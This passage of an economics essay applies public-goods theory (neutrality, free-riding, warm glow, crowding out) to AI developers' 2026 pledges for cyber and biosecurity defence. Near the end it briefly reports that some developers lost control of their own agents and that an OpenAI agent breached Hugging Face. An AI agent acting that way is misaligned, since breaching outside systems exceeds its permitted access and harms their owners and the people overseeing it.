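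Warr's proof works by adding up the givers' budgets. Under the stopping rule, what each giver keeps depends only on the total given, G, and not on the giver's own wealth. In the example, each keeps nine times G. The givers' combined wealth must equal everything they keep plus G, and only one value of G satisfies that equation. A transfer between givers doesn't change their combined wealth, so it changes neither G nor what anyone keeps. The firm that received a dollar must therefore have given a dollar more, and the firm that lost it a dollar less. If tastes differ, each giver keeps a different multiple of G, but the same argument applies.

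The theorem assumes that there is one public good, that everyone whose wealth changes was already giving, and that nobody loses more than they were giving. The laboratory experiment in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* produced totals consistent with the theorem, although individual players adjusted their gifts by less than it predicts.

The result changes if a transfer pushes some firms out of the set of givers. If one firm has 300 and the other four have 50 each, the rich firm gives 30 and keeps 270. At that total, only a firm with more than 270 would want to add anything, so the other four give nothing. The total of 30 is nearly three times what five equal firms supplied from the same combined wealth. Concentrating wealth raises the total because the rich firm's own benefit from defence, measured in dollars, is a larger share of everyone's combined benefit. Equalising wealth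 can therefore reduce the voluntary total, which Andreoni and Kanbur count among the surprises of the 1986 paper.

A group in which one rich developer already pays for most of the defence may also find it hard to agree on anything better. The efficient level in this unequal group is still 50. Under Lindahl taxes, which charge each member in proportion to its benefit, the rich firm would go on paying 30 and the other four would pay 5 each. Those four would vote against this arrangement because it would leave them worse off. They already get 30 of defence free, and another 20 isn't worth 5 to a firm with only 50 to spend. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) show that everyone gains from the move if wealth is not too unequal or the group is large enough.

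### Why more beneficiaries widen the gap

Cyber defence protects far more than five organisations. The table shows the original example, in which every firm has 100, for groups of different sizes.

| Number of firms | Gift per firm | Voluntary total | Efficient level | Voluntary total as share of efficient level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10 | 100% |
| 5 | 2.17 | 10.87 | 50 | 22% |
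| 20 | 0.55 | 11.05 | 200 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 11.10 | 1,000 | 1.1% |

Going from five firms to a hundred raises total voluntary giving by about 2% but raises the efficient level twentyfold. Each added firm benefits from every dollar in the fund, so each dollar is worth more to the group, but no firm considers this when deciding how much to give.

Beneficiaries who give nothing also widen the gap. Suppose 95 hospitals and utilities depend on the fund that the five developers pay for, and each has wealth of 50 and the same tastes as the developers. None of them gives, because when the fund totals 10.87, only an organisation with wealth above 97.83 would contribute. The voluntary total stays at 10.87 while the efficient level rises from 50 to 525, so the developers now supply 2% of the efficient level instead of 22%.

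Olson concluded that the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) object to this in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*. They point out that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, and that very large constituencies in the United States, such as women, have produced much larger social movements than small ones. The standard model supports part of each view. Andreoni and McGuire prove that adding members can never lower the total, so a larger group has at least as much defence but falls further short of the amount it needs. Buchholz and colleagues likewise describe underprovision as particularly serious in large economies.

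The share of members who give is also smaller in larger groups. In the example, a firm gives only if its wealth exceeds nine times the total given. With five firms already giving, each with wealth of 100, that threshold is 97.8, so a newcomer with 99 would contribute. With twenty such firms, the threshold is 99.4 and the same newcomer would give nothing. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that as an economy whose members differ in wealth grows, the fraction who contribute shrinks towards zero, until only the very richest give.

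Andreoni meant this as an argument against the model. Most American households gave to charity in the 1980s, and a theory in which only the very rich give can't explain why. Bernheim (1986) had already concluded that the central assumption, that people care about their gifts only as additions to the total, has "untenable implications". This criticism applies most strongly to using the model for donations by millions of households. Among a handful of companies, it is not absurd to predict that only a few will give, and that roughly describes the situation in 2026. But the standard model predicts that the richest firms will give, and Apple and Nvidia have not given a figure for any support for societal defence.

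### Firms that count only profit

The standard model was built for people, and it fits companies imperfectly. A household that has already spent a lot on itself gets less from spending another dollar that way, but a company that answers to shareholders values each extra dollar of profit equally, however much it already has. The company's wealth therefore doesn't affect its decision to fund defence, which depends on how much of the benefit the company itself receives.

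Suppose defence is worth V ln G to society as a whole, where V measures how much society has at stake. Firm i keeps a share sᵢ of that benefit, perhaps because it suffers fewer attacks itself or has healthier customers to sell to. Its profit from giving is

sᵢ V ln G − gᵢ

One more dollar of defence is worth sᵢV/G to the firm and costs it $1, so the firm is willing to pay until G = sᵢV, where the benefit equals the cost. The same dollar is worth V/G to society, so the efficient level is G = V.

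In an invented example, V is $10 billion and three developers have shares of 2%, 1.5% and 1%. Deciding alone, they would want total funding of $200 million, $150 million and $100 million respectively. The 2% firm pays $200 million. One more dollar would then be worth $50 to society, but only 75 cents to the second firm and 50 cents to the third, so neither adds anything. The voluntary total is 2% of the efficient level, the same percentage as the largest firm's share.

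The two firms that give nothing do not reduce the total by abstaining. If someone persuaded the second firm to contribute $50 million, the first would cut its own gift to $150 million and the total would stay at $200 million. A refusal by the largest firm does matter in this version, because the second firm would give only $150 million in its place, a quarter less than before. If two firms tie for the largest share, the theory determines their combined gift but not how they divide it.

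Cooperation among developers raises the total, but not by enough. If the three firms signed a binding agreement to maximise their joint profit, they would act like one firm with 4.5% of the benefit and pay $450 million, which is 4.5% of the efficient level. The other 95.5% of the benefit goes to hospitals, banks, utilities and everyone who depends on them, none of whom is party to the agreement.

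The result that a 2% share yields 2% of the efficient level assumes that the value of defence grows with the logarithm of spending. If it grew with the square root of spending, as in Bergstrom's lecture example, a 2% share would yield only 0.04%. If returns fell off faster than under the logarithm, so that doubling the fund cut the value of the next dollar to a quarter of what it was, the same share would yield 14%. The voluntary total falls short under all of these curves, but nobody knows the true one, so any forecast of the size of the shortfall depends on a guess.

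Olson had reached the same stopping rule in 1965. In his account, a member pays until its fraction of the group's gain from one more unit equals the cost of that unit. Once the member with the largest fraction has bought what it wants, the smaller members already have more than they would have bought for themselves, so they pay nothing. Olson called this a "surprising tendency for the 'exploitation' of the great by the small", and added in a footnote that he meant no moral judgement by the word "exploitation". His examples were NATO and the United Nations, where large countries seemed to pay more than their share of the cost.

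Olson thought that a large member's threat to cut its gift unless the others pay would rarely be credible, because the large member would lose most if it carried out the threat. He also saw an effect that could make the burden less uneven. A member that has paid a lot is poorer and values its remaining money more, while the members who enjoy free defence are in effect richer and may want more defence. The standard model includes this effect, which is why all five equal firms give something in that model, while a single firm pays for everything in the profit version.

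A theory based on stakes fits the 2026 record better than one based on wealth. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the kind of models that make attacks easier, so they may have more to lose than Apple or Nvidia if attacks multiply and the public blames AI companies. But the fit is imperfect. Two firms are paying large sums at once, which the profit version allows only if their stakes are equal. OpenAI also pledged $1 billion after Anthropic had committed $100 million in credits, although both models predict that one firm's gift should reduce another's. The perceived threat grew over those months, which raised V, so the order of the pledges is not a clean test of this prediction.

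### Which assumptions AI developers break

Every result so far assumes that a firm cares about its gift only for what it adds to the total. Developers probably violate this assumption more clearly than any of the others. Their staff may take satisfaction in giving, which economists call warm glow, and their credits can yield joint products such as new customers. A firm with such motives has a reason to keep giving past the total at which it would otherwise stop. If these motives are strong, they also weaken the offsetting, so a firm's refusal to give reduces the fund by more than the standard model implies.

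In these models, each firm also treats the others' gifts as fixed. That assumption suits strangers better than it suits half a dozen companies that watch one another closely and sign joint letters. Faias and colleagues review what happens when economists relax it. If each firm expects the others to give more when it gives more, the total rises above the standard result. Firms can reach an efficient outcome if they agree on how much each should give and follow a rule of reciprocity, under which each must match what the others do. Yet Faias and colleagues regard the choice of expectations as arbitrary, and one economist they cite argued that the only consistent expectation is that others will give less. The August letter contained no amounts, so its signatories had not agreed on what each should give.

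A developer that can supply a dollar's worth of credits for 40 cents will supply more of them than if it paid full price. In the profit version, the firm with a 2% share would fund $500 million of defence, valued at list price, instead of $200 million. But if society could also obtain defence at 40 cents on the dollar, the efficient level would rise in the same proportion. The firm would still supply 2% of it, leaving the proportional gap unchanged.

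Differences in cost undermine the neutrality theorem, since shifting wealth towards a giver with lower costs can buy more defence. Market power also undermines it. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality depends on givers ignoring the effect of their gifts on the relative prices of other goods. A developer that sets the price of its own models and gives away computing capacity it could have sold may well take that effect into account.

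Developers also fund more than one kind of defence, and Warr warned that the original proof doesn't extend directly to several public goods. Later work showed that part of the result still holds. Suppose one firm funds only software repair, a second funds only the detection of outbreaks, and a third funds both. If wealth moves from the first firm to the second, the first gives less for repair and the second gives more for detection. The third then moves money from detection to repair, and both totals return to their original levels. Without a firm that funds both, repair would lose money and detection would gain it. The OpenAI Foundation plans to fund both biosecurity and cybersecurity, so it could offset shifts between them in this way.

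All the examples add gifts together, which assumes that any dollar spent on defence can replace any other. That method doesn't work for some defences, which are only as good as their weakest part or depend on the single best effort.

Developers also differ from ordinary donors in that their own products add to the danger, which makes their gifts hard to interpret. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads*, Kotchen (2007) studied givers of this kind, such as people who pay to offset their carbon emissions, and found that average donations don't fall to zero as the economy grows. The five-firm example shows why. If each firm's products undo 5 of the fund's work, the first 25 in gifts only repairs the damage. Each firm now gives 7.07, more than three times as much as before, for a total of 35.33. Protection after the damage is 10.33, slightly less than the 10.87 the firms had when their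 products did no harm. With a hundred such firms, each would still give about 5.11. Firms that cause harm can therefore give generously and still leave a serious shortage of defence.

The case depends most on the assumption that each giver counts only its own benefit. A foundation with a public mission need not do so. In the profit version, a giver that counted everyone's benefit would behave as if its share were 100%, and would pay until the fund reached the efficient level or its money ran out. A single such giver could fund the efficient level if it were rich enough. The OpenAI Foundation has a public mission, but its planned grants for societal defence are a small part of what it has committed to give. If the foundation did pay for everything, a developer that counted only profit would have no reason to contribute.

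## The case that firms' own motives will carry the funding

In the standard model, a developer values a rival's dollar in the defence fund as much as its own, so it gives less when another firm gives. Real givers tend to care whether the gift is theirs. A company that pays to protect a hospital can tell its staff and customers what it did, which it can't do with a rival's gift. If motives like this are strong enough, firms may keep giving whatever the others do.

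### Adding warm glow to the five-firm example

Andreoni (1989) formalised this idea in *Giving with Impure Altruism*, with a model in which people get a warm glow from the act of giving. Andreoni (1990) applied it to charity in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, and named social pressure, guilt and sympathy as other possible motives. The altruism is "impure" only in that givers want something for themselves as well as the public good.

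In the five-firm example, each firm now makes this expression as large as possible:

(1 − a − b) ln x + a ln G + b ln g

As before, x is what the firm keeps, g is its own gift, G is the total, and a, the weight on defence, is 0.1. The new weight, b, is the value the firm puts on its own gift as such. Set it at 0.02 and take it from the weight on own uses, which falls from 0.9 to 0.88. A dollar given now brings the firm two benefits, so it stops giving when

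0.88/x = 0.1/G + 0.02/g

With five equal firms, G is 5g, so the right-hand side is 0.04/g and x = 22g. Each firm has 100 to divide between x and g, so it gives 4.35, and the five together give 21.7.

A weight of only 0.02 has doubled the total because the firms' original gifts were so small. At the old gift of 2.17, the glow from one more dollar is worth exactly as much to the firm as the extra defence.

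Even so, the voluntary total of 21.7 is only 43% of the original efficient level of 50. If the givers' satisfaction also counts as a benefit, the efficient level rises to 60 and the voluntary total is 36% of it.

Warm glow changes the effect of a refusal more than it changes the size of the shortfall. If one of the five firms gives nothing, the other four raise their gifts to 4.86 each and the total falls to 19.5. They replace 48% of the missing gift, compared with 97% in the standard model. When a philanthropist adds 5 to the fund, the total rises by 2.9 instead of 0.11. Andreoni called this incomplete crowding out, and it follows from the assumption that people care whether a gift is their own or someone else's.

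The difference is greatest in large groups. The efficient levels in this table include the givers' satisfaction.

| Number of firms | Gift per firm | Voluntary total | Efficient level | Share of efficient level | Share without warm glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.00 | 12.0 | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 4.35 | 21.7 | 60 | 36% | 22% |
| 20 | 2.76 | 55.2 | 240 | 23% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 2.33 | 233.1 | 1,200 | 19% | 1.1% |

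In the standard model, which leaves out warm glow, a hundred firms give barely more in total than five. Adding warm glow makes the hundred firms' total more than ten times as large, because each firm wants to have given something itself. On this account, persuading Apple or Nvidia to contribute is well worth the effort, whereas under the standard model it looked almost pointless.

These results depend on b, which nobody has measured for an AI developer. For the five firms to reach the original efficient level of 50, b would have to be 0.072, nearly three-quarters of the weight they put on defence. The results also depend on the assumption of logarithmic utility. Kotchen and Wagner show in *Crowding In with Impure Altruism* that with other tastes, warm glow can increase crowding out instead of reducing it.

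Warm glow also depends on the size of the gift, not the need. Suppose the same five firms protect the 95 hospitals and utilities from the earlier example, which give nothing themselves. The efficient level is then about 525, but the firms still give 21.7, or about 4% of it.

### Whose satisfaction counts in a company

A company has no feelings, so a positive b must reflect the satisfaction of people who can influence what the company does. In *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, Bénabou and Tirole (2010) distinguish three meanings of corporate social responsibility. A firm may be taking a longer view of its profits, it may be doing good on behalf of stakeholders, such as investors, customers and employees, who want to act through it, or its insiders may be giving its money to causes of their own. The profit motive requires no warm glow, but the wishes of stakeholders and insiders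 are a reasonable company equivalent of b.

Anthropic's insiders are unusually open about what they want. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company's seven co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said the company might make choices that "feel in conflict with just the pure commercial interests of the business".

A corporate gift costs a founder who has made such a pledge little. If the founder owns 2% of the company, a $100 gift reduces the founder's wealth by $2. Of that, $1.60 was going to charity anyway, so the founder gives up only 40 cents of personal spending, and the other shareholders pay $98. Founders like this have good reason to favour corporate giving, which supports the case that the funding will continue.

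In a 1970 article in the *New York Times Magazine*, Milton Friedman objected to executives spending on social causes at the expense of returns. He argued that such executives are spending the shareholders' money, and that shareholders could give it away themselves if they wanted to. He thought executives should make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom.

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept that managers should serve shareholders but deny that shareholders want only money. Many people pay extra for fair-trade coffee or a cleaner car, and they may want the companies they own to behave in the same way. In the authors' model, each shareholder puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on harm to others. A shareholder votes for a less profitable action if

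λ × (harm avoided) > profit lost

Suppose a developer could give defenders two months with a new model before selling it to everyone. The delay costs $30 million in profit and prevents $200 million of damage from attacks. Every shareholder with a λ above 0.15 would vote for it. The shareholders couldn't achieve the same result with $30 million in dividends, because they have no model to give defenders. Hart and Zingales call such cases non-separable, since the company's business and the harm come from the same technology.

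A cash gift to the volunteers who maintain PHP is different, because any shareholder can send one. Hart and Zingales concede that Friedman is right about charity of this kind. Their argument therefore supports developers' decisions about access and release much better than it supports cash gifts.

Shareholders may also have reason to support cash donations by the firm. Morgan and Tumlinson (2019), in *Corporate Provision of Public Goods*, point out that shareholders who give separately free-ride on one another. Imagine a firm with 1,000 equal shareholders, each of whom gets one cent of benefit from a dollar spent on defence. None of them would give a dollar to receive a cent. But if the firm gives $1,000, each shareholder loses $1 in dividends and gains $10 of defence. They should all approve, and want the firm to keep giving until another dollar is worth only a tenth of a cent to each of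 them, which is their share of its cost. In Morgan and Tumlinson's model, the shareholders end up "poorer but happier", and everyone else gets more of the public good too.

This may be the best theoretical argument for corporate giving, since it doesn't depend on warm glow or higher sales. However, the manager in the model counts only benefits to shareholders. If the owners receive 5% of the benefit of defence, the firm stops giving when another dollar of funding is worth $1 to them and $20 to society.

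The owners' share of the benefit could be larger than it looks, because investors with diversified portfolios also own part of the banks, utilities and hospital chains that attackers would target. They gain when a developer pays to protect those companies. Hart and Zingales discuss earlier work on such investors, who care more about the combined value of their holdings than about any single company. One risk identified in that work is that managers who maximise combined value may exploit the companies' joint monopoly power.

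Shareholders also disagree with one another. Some investors in a listed developer will care about cyberattacks, others about jobs or the climate, and many only about the return. Hart and Zingales want companies to ask them by holding a vote, which would also ease Friedman's worry about managers who indulge themselves, as Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits* explains. But in a passage quoted by ProMarket, the two economists say they cannot rule out that maximising market value is the best available goal when owners' social preferences differ widely.

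Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund comes close to what they recommend, because it needs stockholder approval. The vote was to follow the company's stock-market listing, which could come as early as November 2026, according to *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. New investors who bought shares for the return would therefore have a say, along with the founders and early backers.

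### What a developer gets back

Giving can also benefit the giver through joint products such as sales or reputation. Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler analysed joint products in 1984 for consumers choosing between an ordinary good and one with both private and public benefits. In *Impure Public Goods and the Comparative Statics of Environmentally Friendly Consumption* (2003), Kotchen applied their analysis to "green" products, which benefit both the buyer and the environment.

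Credits are a mixed good of this kind. Suppose a developer gives a utility $500,000 in credits, which cost $200,000 to supply. If half of such recipients later buy $500,000 of model use each, and the developer makes $300,000 on each purchase, the average gift brings back $150,000, or 75 cents for each dollar the developer spends.

To see what this does to the total, return to the firm that counts only profit. In the earlier example, society had $10 billion at stake, and a firm with 2% of the benefit paid until the fund reached $200 million. If every dollar given now returns r dollars in profit, the net cost of a dollar is 1 − r, and the firm pays until

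G = sV/(1 − r)

where s is its share of the benefit and V is the stake. With a return of 50 cents it pays $400 million, with 75 cents $800 million, and with 90 cents $2 billion. It reaches the efficient level of $10 billion when the return is 98 cents, because the firm's own 2% share of the benefit covers the rest. If the return is above a dollar, the gift is simply good advertising, and the firm will expand it until the extra customers run out.

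These comparisons assume that the developer wins its customers from rivals, so society gains nothing from the sales. They also assume that the hundredth recipient is as likely to become a customer as the first, which favours the argument. Still, a firm only has to recover most of its money to fund a great deal of defence, even if it isn't public-spirited.

Developers can gain from funding defence in several ways besides winning customers. They run open-source software in their own systems, so a patch they fund protects them as well. Giving may also help them recruit. Besley and Ghatak (2007) note in *Retailing public goods* that the logic of ethical products extends to labour markets, and they cite a model in which firms use social responsibility to attract motivated workers. If 3,000 employees would each accept $10,000 less a year to work for a company they were proud of, the company could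 spend $30 million a year on defence at no net cost.

A disaster blamed on AI would hurt every developer's sales and could bring stricter rules. Developers therefore share a strong interest in preventing one, but prevention benefits the whole industry, including firms that paid nothing, so each firm still has a reason to free-ride. The exception is when the public could trace the disaster to one company's model, because a developer that fears being named has a reason to pay that its rivals don't share.

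A good reputation, by contrast, belongs to the firm that earned it. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) uses this to explain why firms join voluntary environmental programmes. Members share a reputation that outsiders can't use, and the environment improves as a by-product. The August letter on cyber defence could work similarly, though it does little to distinguish any one of the more than 150 organisations behind it. A billion-dollar pledge in one company's name distinguishes that company far better.

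### How competition limits the gains

Besley and Ghatak ask what happens when firms compete for customers who care. Some customers value a public good and will pay more for a brand that contributes to it, while others want only the product. Firms can enter freely, so they make no profit in the long run, and the ethical brand's higher price exactly covers its contribution. In their notation, contributions stop where

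f′(nθ) = α

where n is the number of caring customers, θ is the contribution that comes with each sale, f′ is what one such customer would pay for one more unit of the public good, and α is the cost of that unit. Samuelson's condition requires n × f′ = α instead. With 1,000 caring customers, the market stops when a dollar of defence is worth $1 to each of them, and so $1,000 to all of them. That is the same total the customers would have reached by giving voluntarily.

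All the caring customers would be better off if every ethical brand contributed somewhat more. But a rival could then win them over with a slightly lower price and a slightly smaller contribution. The result is essentially the same if customers also get a warm glow from contributing through their purchases.

AI developers face less competitive pressure than coffee sellers, because there are few of them at the frontier. Besley and Ghatak observe that firms with some monopoly power could spend their extra profits on social responsibility. Funding for defence therefore depends partly on how long the leading developers keep that power. If cheaper models catch up, a developer will find it harder to include a contribution to defence in its prices.

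Customers also need a reason to believe the promise. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a firm that breaks its promise saves the money at once, but with probability q someone finds out and it loses its ethical customers for good. For each dollar of promised contributions, the firm must earn an extra profit of at least

(1 − β)/(qβ)

where β measures how much it values next year's profit compared with this year's. If β is 0.9 and there is an even chance of detection, the extra profit must be 22 cents. If the chance of detection is one in ten, it must be $1.11. Promises that outsiders can check are thus much cheaper to keep credible, and Besley and Ghatak suggest that this is why firms invite charities to inspect them. A developer that published how much of its pledged model use defenders had actually consumed would gain in the same way.

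The extra profit also helps explain why companies often describe virtue as good business. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's founders believe that safety and social benefit "go hand in hand with profits". Anthropic has also called public benefit and commercial success "often strongly synergistic". In the model, such claims can be sincere, because a firm that promises more has to earn more for anyone to have reason to trust it.

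Joint products can even reduce the total amount of defence. Kotchen (2006), in *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods*, found that markets for green goods may help or harm the environment, depending on what people would otherwise have done. Similarly, a bank might cancel its annual donation to open-source maintainers because its new AI supplier already "supports defenders". If the supplier's contribution is smaller than the cancelled donation, or does less good, the result is weaker defence. Morgan and Tumlinson summarise another of Kotchen's results: a mixed good leaves the total unchanged if it supplies its two parts no more efficiently than people could buy them separately, so bundling must make defence cheaper to add anything.

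A firm can sometimes provide a public good more cheaply than a charity could. Besley and Ghatak compare a shoe manufacturer that stops using child labour with a company that sponsors the arts. The manufacturer can change its own factories far more cheaply than a charity could, but has no such advantage in running an opera house. An AI developer has a similar advantage in giving defenders early access to its model and in providing engineers who know the model. Paying a PHP maintainer's salary is more like running the opera house, because a foundation could do it just as well.

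### Which defence pays the developer back

A firm that funds defence for the private return will favour the kind that returns the most to it. Suppose society has $10 billion at stake in scanning software for flaws and another $10 billion in paying people to fix them. Each dollar spent on scanning returns 75 cents to the firm because scanning uses the firm's own model, while wages for repairs return nothing. A firm that receives 2% of the benefit would then spend $800 million on scanning and $200 million on repairs, although society values the two equally. If the scans are of little use without the repairs, much of the $800 million is wasted.

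The pledges of 2026 show the same tilt, since nearly all of their value is use of the giver's own models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, "the billion is credit against OpenAI's own products". This doesn't prove a commercial motive, because a developer that cared only about defence might also give what it can supply most cheaply. But a developer that cared above all about defence would presumably notice if defenders also needed other kinds of help.

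Recipients who are easy to recognise should also attract funding. Most people understand why a water utility matters, and its managers may buy AI services for years. A maintainer of an obscure software library has no budget and no public profile, even if thousands of utilities depend on the code. Firms have even less commercial reason to fund protection against engineered disease, because protective masks and cleaner indoor air win few customers for a language model. This is probably why the pledge for this kind of work came from OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and not from a company's sales budget.

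Anthropic draws a similar line when describing its own giving. When it announced the Public Benefit Fund, it said that some of its activities have "both a public benefit component and for-profit value", and that it keeps these inside the company. Its examples were safety research, applied biomedical research, and discounts on its Claude models for nonprofits and scientific institutions. The fund is meant to allow other kinds of giving, on a larger scale.

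Credits for defenders look much like the discounts on that list. If they belong there, Anthropic acknowledges that they are partly commercial, and it would have a business reason to continue them. The fund would have to cover gifts with no business value. But it reserves nothing for defence, so neither the discounts nor the fund provides an assured source of money for a maintainer's salary.

### The charge that the pledges are marketing

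Some security practitioners doubt that the developers' appeals are generous. CPO Magazine's *"Limited Window" to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort* collected their reactions to the August letter. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security firm Xcape, saw a little of "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution" in it. He wanted the signatories to risk substantial money of their own before asking taxpayers to fund new products, and he wanted public money to pay first for basics such as backups and taking industrial controllers off the public internet. These basics don't require a frontier model, so developers have the least to gain from them.

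John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, asked why companies that earn billions from the security community don't provide threat intelligence free to everyone and some services free to towns that can't afford them. He credited the companies that already do. OpenAI's $1 billion pledge, made a week after the letter, partly addresses his complaint, since local governments are among the intended recipients. But subsidised access to a model still falls short of a free service that a town without security staff could use.

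Several of the AI companies that backed the letter had recently lost control of their own agents. Jake Williams of IANS Research, a security advisory firm, read the warnings as an attempt to turn "we screwed up" into a message that AI-powered break-ins are inevitable. If he is right, the money these companies spend to improve their reputations goes partly to repairing damage they did themselves.

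The timing of the pledges gives reason to suspect self-interest. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) noted that OpenAI's pledge came after one of its agents had breached Hugging Face, and while both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, likewise placed Anthropic's share pledge in the context of its coming listing and growing public hostility to AI. ABC News reported that critics see such donations as an attempt to win goodwill.

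But the threat was also growing in these months, so a developer that cared only about defenders would also have had reason to act in September, and we can't tell the two motives apart from timing alone. A drop in giving after the listings were over and attention had moved elsewhere would be stronger evidence of self-interest.

The companies reply that their giving is part of their purpose. OpenAI said its goal was to make "the systems Americans depend on harder to attack and easier to repair". Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work with nonprofits, told the Associated Press that this work is "so core to who we are as a public benefit corporation". That legal form commits a company to balance profit with the public good. Daniela Amodei added that it helps investors, employees and outsiders hold Anthropic to its intentions.

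A blunter reply, which the companies don't make, is that a donor's wish for good publicity doesn't make a utility's systems any less secure. That seems right, but motives still matter, mainly because they affect what the donor will fund next and for how long.

Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that public benefit corporations can be meaningful, but that without tax reform nothing guarantees they will act in the public interest. In DeVaan's view, the companies' wealth "belongs to the public in the first place", which would make even a sincere, lasting gift a poor substitute for letting the public decide how to spend the money.

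## The case that gifts displace public money and public rules

Even a sincere and useful gift from a developer can leave society no better defended if the government responds by spending less. Economists call this budget crowding out. In donor crowding out, the donor cuts back instead. Some critics also fear that if developers pay voluntarily, legislators may see less need to regulate them or to impose a levy, a compulsory charge on an industry's firms. The opposite view is that gifts show governments what is worth funding and create work that only public money will pay for.

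### Government as one more contributor

Economists had mostly asked whether government grants reduce private donations. Heutel (2009), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, also modelled the reverse. Each person i has income yᵢ, gives gᵢ and pays a tax τᵢ. All the gifts and taxes go to one public good, so its total, G, is their sum. A benevolent government sets the taxes to make this expression as large as possible:

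γ₁U(y₁ − g₁ − τ₁, G) + … + γₙU(yₙ − gₙ − τₙ, G)

Here U is a person's well-being, which depends on G and on what that person has left to spend. γᵢ is the weight the government puts on person i.

A person's gift and tax appear in the expression only as a sum. Suppose one person gives $10 more than before. If the government cuts that person's tax by $10, everyone has the same amount of money as before, and the public good receives the same total funding. No other set of taxes can do better. If one could, the government could have reached the same result before the gift by adding $10 to that person's tax, and it had already chosen the best taxes available. The gift therefore displaces public spending dollar for dollar.

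Suppose a government wants the country to have $100 million of defence and pays for all of it. A developer then gives $10 million. If the government cares only about the total, it cuts its own spending to $90 million. The country still has $100 million of defence, and the developer has in effect given $10 million to the treasury, which uses it for roads or lower taxes.

In Heutel's model, the saving returns to the giver through a lower tax on that person alone. In practice, it would usually go to taxpayers at large, who end up richer by the amount of the gift. A government might therefore treat the gift as extra national income, which it is when the giver is foreign, as OpenAI is for Ukraine. If a government planning to spend $100 million on defence devotes 5% of extra income to it, a $10 million gift raises the total it wants to $100.5 million. The government then cuts its own spending by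 $9.5 million, to $90.5 million, so the developer's gift adds $0.5 million of defence.

If habit or law fixes the budget, the government still spends 100 and the total rises to 110. Real governments probably fall somewhere between these cases. For example, *Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education* (2012) estimated that each dollar donated to American public colleges displaced 83 cents of state funding. Heutel doubts the assumption that government is benevolent, and without it the offset may be smaller. An official who wants credit for a security programme won't necessarily cut it because a company has started a similar one.

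The government's existing spending also limits how much of it a gift can displace. If the government spends 4 on open-source maintenance, a gift of 10 for that purpose displaces at most 4. But the gift may stop the government from starting a programme it would otherwise have created, which won't appear as a cut in any budget.

Displacement of this kind isn't obviously bad, because the country in the example has as much defence as before and 10 more to spend on other things. It becomes harmful when the gift is a poor replacement for the spending it displaces. Suppose the developer gives credits with a list price of 10, which replace only 4 of what the government used to buy. A government that knew this would cut its spending by 4, but one that believed the list price would cut it by 10, leaving the country with 94 of defence, less than the 100 it would have had without the gift.

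A temporary gift, such as OpenAI's six months of Daybreak support, carries a similar risk. If a state lets two analysts go because it has free access to a model, it may have neither the analysts nor the access when the support ends.

The outcome also depends on who moves first. If the government commits its 100 first, the developer can add to it. If the developer gives first and expects the government to bring the total to 100 regardless, its gift won't change the total, so a developer that cared only about defence would give nothing. But a developer that gives for warm glow or new customers will give in either case. The motives that make corporate funding dependable can therefore sustain it even when it adds nothing to the country's defence.

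### How gifts can draw public money in

The displacement argument depends on two assumptions, that the government knows what the money will achieve and that a private dollar has the same effect as a public one. Both are doubtful for AI-assisted security.

Suppose officials think a $10 million patching scheme has a 30% chance of preventing $20 million of damage and will otherwise achieve nothing. The expected benefit is $6 million, so they don't fund it. A developer then pays for a trial at a few water utilities. The trial works, and the officials raise their estimate to 80%. The expected benefit is now $16 million, so the scheme is worth its cost.

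Heutel models this kind of signal with the roles reversed. The government knows which charities are good, and its grants reassure private donors. Heutel found strong evidence of this effect in charities' tax returns. An AI developer knows more about its model than the government does, but it also sells that model. Free trials are an ordinary way to sell software, so officials should give more weight to results they can check than to the gift.

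Governments can also tie their own spending to private gifts. In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro (2026) proposed that Congress create a one-time $500 million matching credit programme for using frontier models to find and fix flaws in critical or widely used systems. They wrote in April, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos and Project Glasswing, and wanted the government to boost such efforts. If the government matched gifts dollar for dollar, a developer's $10 million would add $10 million in public spending, whereas the displacement view predicts that public spending would fall.

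Matching has weaknesses of its own. Congress might take the money from another security programme, and then total public spending wouldn't rise. It might also match gifts that developers would have made anyway. Security practitioners had already complained that the August letter was the industry asking governments to buy its products, and matching would invite the same complaint if the public half paid for access to the donors' own models.

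Free scanning creates work, which is the strongest reason to expect more public money. Suppose a public agency employs ten engineers who can each repair ten flaws a month, and its tools find 60 flaws a month. An eleventh engineer would have nothing to repair. A developer then provides free scans that find 300. The ten engineers can repair only 100, so each of the next 20 engineers hired would repair ten more, and the agency has a good reason to ask for a larger payroll. Economists call the scans and the engineers complements, because having more of one makes the other more valuable.

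Glasswing's scans had much the same effect in 2026. When Anthropic responded with $35 million in credits, TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) remarked that "credits are not maintainers", since a project needs people before it can use the credits. There is therefore a strong reason to pay more people, but a government can still leave the flaws unrepaired or leave volunteers to deal with them.

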